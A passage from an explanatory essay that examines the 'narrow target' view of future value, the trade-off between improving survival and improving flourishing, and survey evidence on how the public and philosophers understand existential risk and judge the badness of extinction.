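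One low score is enough to make the product low. In one of the essay's examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to someone who has good health, money and friends but is severely depressed. That person's life may be much closer to an average one than to the best.

The model illustrates the narrow-target view but isn't evidence that value works this way. If we averaged the five factors instead of multiplying them, about 62% of futures would be mostly great. The model also assumes the factors are independent, but a wise society might do well on all of them and a foolish one badly. If the five factors always had the same score as one another, 13% of futures would be mostly great, even with multiplication.

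*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. This is a serious omission for anyone deciding whether to increase humanity's power. The post also argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth about 10<sup>−20</sup> of a near-best one, which would make improving the future vastly more important than ensuring survival.

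That second conclusion depends on what the mean is compared with. With 100 factors, the mean is less than 10<sup>−30</sup> of a perfect score. But the future at the 99.99th percentile is also worth only a tiny fraction of a perfect score, and the mean is about a tenth of that future's value. Nearly all the expected value comes from futures rarer than one in 10,000.

### Theories that make the target narrow

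On a linear theory, such as the total view, doubling the resources put to equally good use doubles the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's possible influence. If nobody else would use the rest well, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, which stays mostly around one star, would achieve far less. Even a civilisation that used all the galaxies would need to devote most of their resources to whatever produces the most value to achieve most of what was possible.

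Many people would rather say that value has an upper limit, and that common-sense utopia already achieves much of the maximum. But if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. Humanity's contribution is probably so small compared with everything else that the theory is almost linear over the range we can affect, much as in Tarsney and Thomas's results about large populations. An easygoing theory therefore has to limit the value of the difference that *humanity* makes.

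Even then, it matters how the theory combines good and bad things. Suppose *x* star systems, each containing a common-sense utopia, are worth *x*/(*x* + 1). One is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and no number is worth more than 1. Suppose also that a bad system contains enough suffering to cancel one good system. We can apply the formula to the good and bad systems separately and then subtract the results, or we can subtract the number of bad systems from the number of good ones and apply the formula to the difference.

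| Good systems | Bad systems | Value, counted separately | Value, counted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> − 1 | 1 | Just under 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> + 1 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

If goods and bads count separately, one bad system among the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach is enough to prevent a mostly great future. That is the same share as about four millionths of a cent out of today's global wealth of $400 trillion. So again, few possible futures would qualify, because a civilisation would have to eliminate practically everything bad. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, as many people think, the requirement is even stricter.

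Counting jointly makes the theory easygoing, but it has a drawback. In the last row, nearly half of the universe is full of suffering and just over half is happy. If the good and bad systems were equal in number, the future would be no better than extinction, but one more good system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change in the balance could matter so much. Theories that limit only humanity's contribution have a problem too, because they can rank one option above another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

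A jointly counting theory may also favour extinction. If goods are limited and bads are not, a small chance of a universe full of torment can outweigh a large chance of a near-best future. Someone who wants a common-sense utopia to count as good enough may therefore come to doubt that humanity should survive.

### How much better the best could be

On a linear theory, the target becomes narrower if the best use of resources is vastly better than the others. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call the claim that it is vastly better the "extremity of the best". Their precise version excludes harmful uses and uses almost as efficient as the best, and holds if the expected value of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the value of the best use, for the same resources.

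Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is some evidence for large differences, but not for differences close to a factor of a thousand, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that Russell and Dostoevsky were exaggerating.

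There is also evidence on the other side. The perceived brightness of a light rises roughly with the logarithm of its intensity, so each doubling of intensity adds about the same amount of brightness, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this could be true within one kind of pleasure but not between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding a baby may be many times better than eating ice cream.

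MacAskill and Assadi also suggest imagining a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and ten years that are neutral except for three days of the best possible experience. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years. If the first option seems better, you would be judging that the best possible experience isn't much more than a thousand times as good as the best you have had. But people may be unable to imagine what other kinds of minds could feel, since human minds didn't evolve for joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

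Their agnosticism doesn't count much against the narrow-target view, because that view depends on a far weaker claim. If ordinary uses of resources are a third as good as the best uses, a universe full of ordinary uses is still not a mostly great future.

### Would survivors reach the target anyway?

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In a comment that MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track", that is, get closer and closer to the best path.

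In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would come to share the correct moral view and act on it. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but theories of wellbeing that agree on this would favour very different lives in an advanced civilisation.

Past moral progress isn't a reliable guide either. Much of it happened because the victims of injustice protested. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest. Digital minds might not complain if their makers designed them not to.

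Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may seem alien to most people, who might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it so that they don't have to change. If there aren't, nothing obvious would draw people with different starting points to the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently, and then each would think the other was wasting most of the universe. (The forum post complains that all this assumes people would find moral truth through reflection, if they found it at all.)

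Enormous wealth might help, because people eventually run out of things they want for themselves and could spend the rest on doing good. So far this effect looks weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish desires, such as a wish to collect galaxies, may also have no limit.

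Compromise looks more promising. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia throughout the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups that want the same thing in different forms have less to offer each other. Someone who wants the whole universe to worship one god may gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with a follower of another god.

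Compromise can fail in several ways. If very few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the correct view. A majority might ban what a minority values most. People could also use threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. If anyone carried out such threats, even on a small scale, the future would not be mostly great on any theory that counts bads separately from goods.

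MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would have less than 1% of its potential value. Some of these arguments persuaded him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%. These are personal judgements, and someone with an easygoing theory could reasonably put the figure many times higher.

### Would anyone accept the gamble?

Many people will dislike the narrow-target view's implication that, if common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of human extinction. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble has an expected value of at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

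MacAskill and Assadi share some of this unease. Their common-sense intuition is that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. But refusing that gamble only requires valuing common-sense utopia at 0.001 or more. This counts heavily against linear theories, which give it a much lower value, but someone could refuse the gamble and still think common-sense utopia is worth 0.3, well short of a mostly great future.

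Intuitions about extinction may also reflect concern for the people who would die, rather than a judgement about the long-run future. Someone can also hope for a risky outcome without being willing to choose it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) notes that it might be very wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf, even if doing so has higher expected value.

Moorhouse has also cautioned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could be far better than today's world, with real joy and freedom, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. The low score means only that another future could have been even better.

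### Measured against the best, or against what people expected

A pleasant future destroys humanity's potential only if people can no longer get beyond it. A common-sense utopia that could still become something better has lost little or no potential. But if humanity locks that utopia in permanently, almost all of the potential is gone on a linear theory, so this is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, even if nobody ever suffers from it.

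A much stricter cut-off doesn't avoid this result. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as something that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. Under the one without limits of the three utilitarian theories in the earlier table, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points more than extinction, so both count as existential catastrophes. Under the other two theories, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, far above the cut-off.

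The definition by expected value compares the future with what people expected. If they were sure of a future worth 0.1 and they get it, they have lost nothing. Reaching a near-best future would then multiply the expected value by at least nine, which would make it an existential eucatastrophe. The same pleasant future can therefore be a catastrophe by the other definition but not by this one.

This contrast is weaker when people are uncertain, because an expected value is an average and most futures may be well below it. In the five-factor model, the expected value is 0.03 and the best feasible future is worth 0.64. The number of futures that fall short by a given amount depends on which of these is the baseline.

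| Baseline | Futures that fall short by more than 50% | Futures that fall short by more than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 99.4% | 86% |
| Expected value | 60% | 32% |

Even by the standard of expected value, most futures in the model involve a loss of over half of that value. A small number of excellent futures raise the average, and about 73% of futures fall below it. About 15% of futures are worth at least twice the average and so could count as eucatastrophes, though very few of those are mostly great.

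The expected-value baseline rises as people improve humanity's prospects, so a future that once matched expectations can later count as a loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill deliberately keep the other baseline, the best feasible future, fixed, because otherwise anything that made every possible future better would also raise the standard, and humanity would seem to have made no progress.

### Survival and flourishing

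The choice of baseline also affects what looks most worth improving. MacAskill divides the expected value of the future into two parts. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future worth almost nothing, and "flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. Using figures close to his own views, suppose that surviving is 80% and flourishing is 10%. The expected value is

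0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

If survival were certain, the expected value would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If flourishing were perfect, it would rise to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
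| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |

The first row might suit someone with an easygoing theory who thinks survivors would probably build something like common-sense utopia. That person would see the two problems as equally large. The narrow-target view makes flourishing look like the bigger problem.

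The gain from survival may be even smaller than 0.02, because a world at high risk of catastrophe would probably have a worse future even if it survived. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run one, flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. Average flourishing is still 10% and average risk is still 20%, but most of the risk is in the badly run world. Removing all the risk would therefore add only 0.0038.

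These figures measure the size of each problem, not how much anyone can do about it. Nobody knows how to bring about perfect flourishing. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* suggests that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, and that progress on it is harder by about the same factor, though both numbers are guesses.

The comparison also depends on what counts as surviving. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and flourishing is 10% because survivors have a 10% chance of a future worth 0.91 and a 90% chance of a comfortable one worth 0.01. The comfortable future isn't close enough to zero to count as an existential catastrophe by *The Basic Case*'s cut-off, so improving on it counts as increasing flourishing. Someone who compares it with the best feasible future might call it an existential catastrophe. By that definition, humanity has only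 an 8% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and flourishing is 91% if it does. Turning every existential catastrophe into a future worth 0.91 would then add 0.83 to the expected value, while making the good futures perfect would add only about 0.007. Reducing existential risk changes from the smaller task to nearly all of the task, even though the possible futures, their values and their probabilities are the same.

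## What people take existential risk to mean, and how bad they judge extinction to be

Critics say that the standard definitions of existential catastrophe rest on values most people don't share. Some writers also expect the public to find a plainer definition, such as extinction, easier to understand. Both claims are about what people think, so surveys and experiments can help test them.

### "Existential risk" in survey questions

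Researchers who study people's opinions often use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in the UK to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), Elga, Zhu and Griffiths studied how people divide resources when the goal is to maximise the probability that humanity survives. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has also used this narrow meaning. Torres quotes its website as defining an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species".

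Surveys about AI often use a broader meaning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some of them answered a narrower version, limited to the next 100 years or to cases where humans can't control AI. The paper labels all the answers as estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. But someone who answered 10% might have meant a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of disempowerment. It is also unclear whether a permanent human dictatorship would count.

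*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people at an event at Harvard, uses the same broad wording for its question on existential risk. Another question is about "the risk of extinction from AI", and a third is about arguments that AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" but doesn't explain the term. A respondent could reasonably have had a different outcome in mind for each question.

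The public may not understand the term the way researchers use it. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter studied how ordinary people understand it in *The ordinary meaning of existential risk* (2022). The Legal Priorities Project, the research group where they worked, thought the answer might help lawmakers. For example, lawmakers might intend a law against "existential risks" to cover permanent dictatorship, while most voters think it is about extinction.

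"Extinction" is a plainer term, but people still imagine different things when they hear it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that participants were about evenly split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. Most assumed a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. Greaves's baseline is a painless extinction, so most people who say how bad extinction would be are judging a different scenario from hers.

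### Parfit's comparison, put to the public

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Parfit's version used 99%, which they lowered to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

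Other participants saw one of four changed versions. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, people became sterile instead of dying. The third kept the original deaths but reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The fourth described that future as very long and "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

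| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

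Parfit was right about most people, at least when they are given no further information. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The results for zebras and sterility support the idea that people focus on the victims, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to rule out chance.

The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the original version. If we count everyone, the share who found extinction uniquely bad falls from 37% to 24% among the Oxford students. Among the British public, it falls from 23% to 19% in the original version and from 77% to 67% in the version with a very good future.

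The table gives only weak support to the claim in *Democratising Risk* that the techno-utopian approach is "not representative of the values of most human beings". People who work on existential risk, or care most about it, did give very different answers from the public. But Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and included only those who called existential risk their most important cause. Such people were likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and there were only 71 of them in the sample.

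The gap between this group and the British public shrinks from 62 percentage points to 18 when the future is described as very good, which suggests that much of their disagreement is about facts rather than values. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, people expected a future without extinction to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse. A total utilitarian who expected the future to be short and mediocre might agree with the majority on the original version of the question.

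However, we can't be sure how much of the change comes from the promise of a better life. In the version with a very good future, humanity is also guaranteed to recover from the smaller catastrophe, while the reminder says only that recovery is possible. That version also mentions that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which would matter to someone who believes in ideal goods even if nobody's life were going to improve. So the 77% probably includes people with several different theories of value.

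Coleman and colleagues asked more directly why extinction would be bad. Their American participants rated a list of possible reasons and most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Only the last concerns the wellbeing of people who would exist anyway, and none is simply about the number of happy lives that would be lost. The answers fit the variety of reasons Ord gives better than they fit total utilitarianism.

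Some people don't think extinction would be bad. Coleman and colleagues asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and one Chinese sample of 143 about extinction in the next 100 years. Between 66% and 70% of each sample called it bad, 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good. Any definition that treats extinction as a catastrophe for everyone therefore conflicts with the stated values of a sizeable minority.

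### Do people value adding happy lives?

People could find extinction terrible without accepting the total view, which also implies that adding happy people makes the world better. In *Population ethical intuitions*, a set of nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that people think it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. On this point, the public seems to agree with the total view and disagree with philosophers like Narveson, who think creating a happy person is neutral.

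Schubert and colleagues got a weaker result when they asked their 183 American participants whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). This is only slightly above the midpoint of 4, though chance would not easily explain the difference.

Participants may also have been counting a new person's effects on others. A reader in the forum discussion *The psychology of population ethics* says it is very hard to get people to think only about the new person, and not about the parents or society. For example, someone may think a happy baby makes the world better mainly because the parents will be delighted. If many participants reasoned like this, the experiments are weaker evidence about whether people value new lives for their own sake.

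In The Unjournal's evaluation of the paper by Caviola and colleagues, Stijn Bruers has only "weak confidence" in the result for another reason. Bruers expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. For example, people might stop favouring extra happy lives if that preference led them to the repugnant conclusion.

The experiments also suggest that people give suffering slightly more weight than happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, argues in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* that the public's views therefore support giving priority to preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings. A slight asymmetry wouldn't make most happy futures worse than extinction, but it might lead people to count a future with a lot of suffering as an existential catastrophe when a strict total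 utilitarian would not.

None of this shows what people think of Torres's plateau. Someone can be glad that one more happy person exists without thinking that a billion comfortable years would be a failure because there could have been more people in other galaxies.

### What philosophers believe

Philosophers' views are more relevant to whether the definitions depend on a theory that experts mostly reject. In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited, completed an online survey. About 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by how good their results are. The figure was 32% for deontology, which emphasises duties, and 37% for virtue ethics, which emphasises character.

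People could choose more than one answer, and only 21% chose consequentialism alone. In a comparable group of departments, that share was 23.6% in 2009 and 21.3% in 2020, so the higher figure of 31% doesn't mean that consequentialism has become more popular.

Total utilitarians are consequentialists, so they make up at most about 31% of the philosophers who answered. But a deontologist can also accept the total view of which outcomes are best. None of the survey's 100 questions was about population ethics, so we can't tell from it how many philosophers hold the total view.

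Other answers bear on what philosophers might count as a good future. On wellbeing, 53% favoured an objective list of goods and 13% hedonism or a similar view, so most would probably want more from the future than pleasure. Only 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected it. Most of the lives in Bostrom's largest estimates of what humanity could lose are those of digital minds, which would add nothing to total wellbeing if they felt nothing.

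Most of the philosophers who answered were men, most worked in the analytic tradition, and more than half were based in the United States, so they don't represent humanity either. But even a representative survey couldn't show which theory of value is correct, because large majorities have been wrong about moral questions before.

A survey can show that a definition of existential risk reflects the values of only a few people. That matters when someone claims to speak for humanity, or asks governments to spend public money on preventing the futures the definition covers. People told that their taxes will reduce "existential risk" can reasonably object if they would have been happy with some of those futures.

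### How much the answers depend on the question

Coleman and colleagues found that the priority people give to reducing extinction risk depends heavily on how they are asked. In 2022, they asked 185 Americans about extinction without giving them other issues to compare it with, and 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. In 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues. On average, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

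The answer options may also affect how many people call extinction bad. When Schubert and colleagues offered only "bad" and "not bad", 78% of participants chose "bad". That is 8 to 12 percentage points more than Coleman and colleagues found when they also offered "good" and "neither good nor bad", although the samples and the exact questions also differed.

Estimates of probability are also hard to interpret. In the 2022 survey, Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction within 100 years, and a median of 30% for how high it would have to be for prevention to be the highest priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The median chance of extinction they required was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half, presumably because the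 question about the city made them notice how much worse extinction would be. Yet they were no more willing than the others to put preventing extinction ahead of problems like healthcare and homelessness.

Coleman and colleagues also tried teaching people to use expected value. In an experiment with 568 Americans, some took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and most of them got the practice questions right. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other problems) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction), those who took the lesson averaged −0.69, compared with −0.68 for those who didn't.

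Perhaps people didn't know how to apply the lesson to extinction, or already reasoned roughly that way. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that people may care more about relieving present suffering than about protecting humanity's future, or may have values that aren't about consequences. If someone puts homeless people first because of what society owes them now, learning to calculate expected value gives that person no reason to change priorities.
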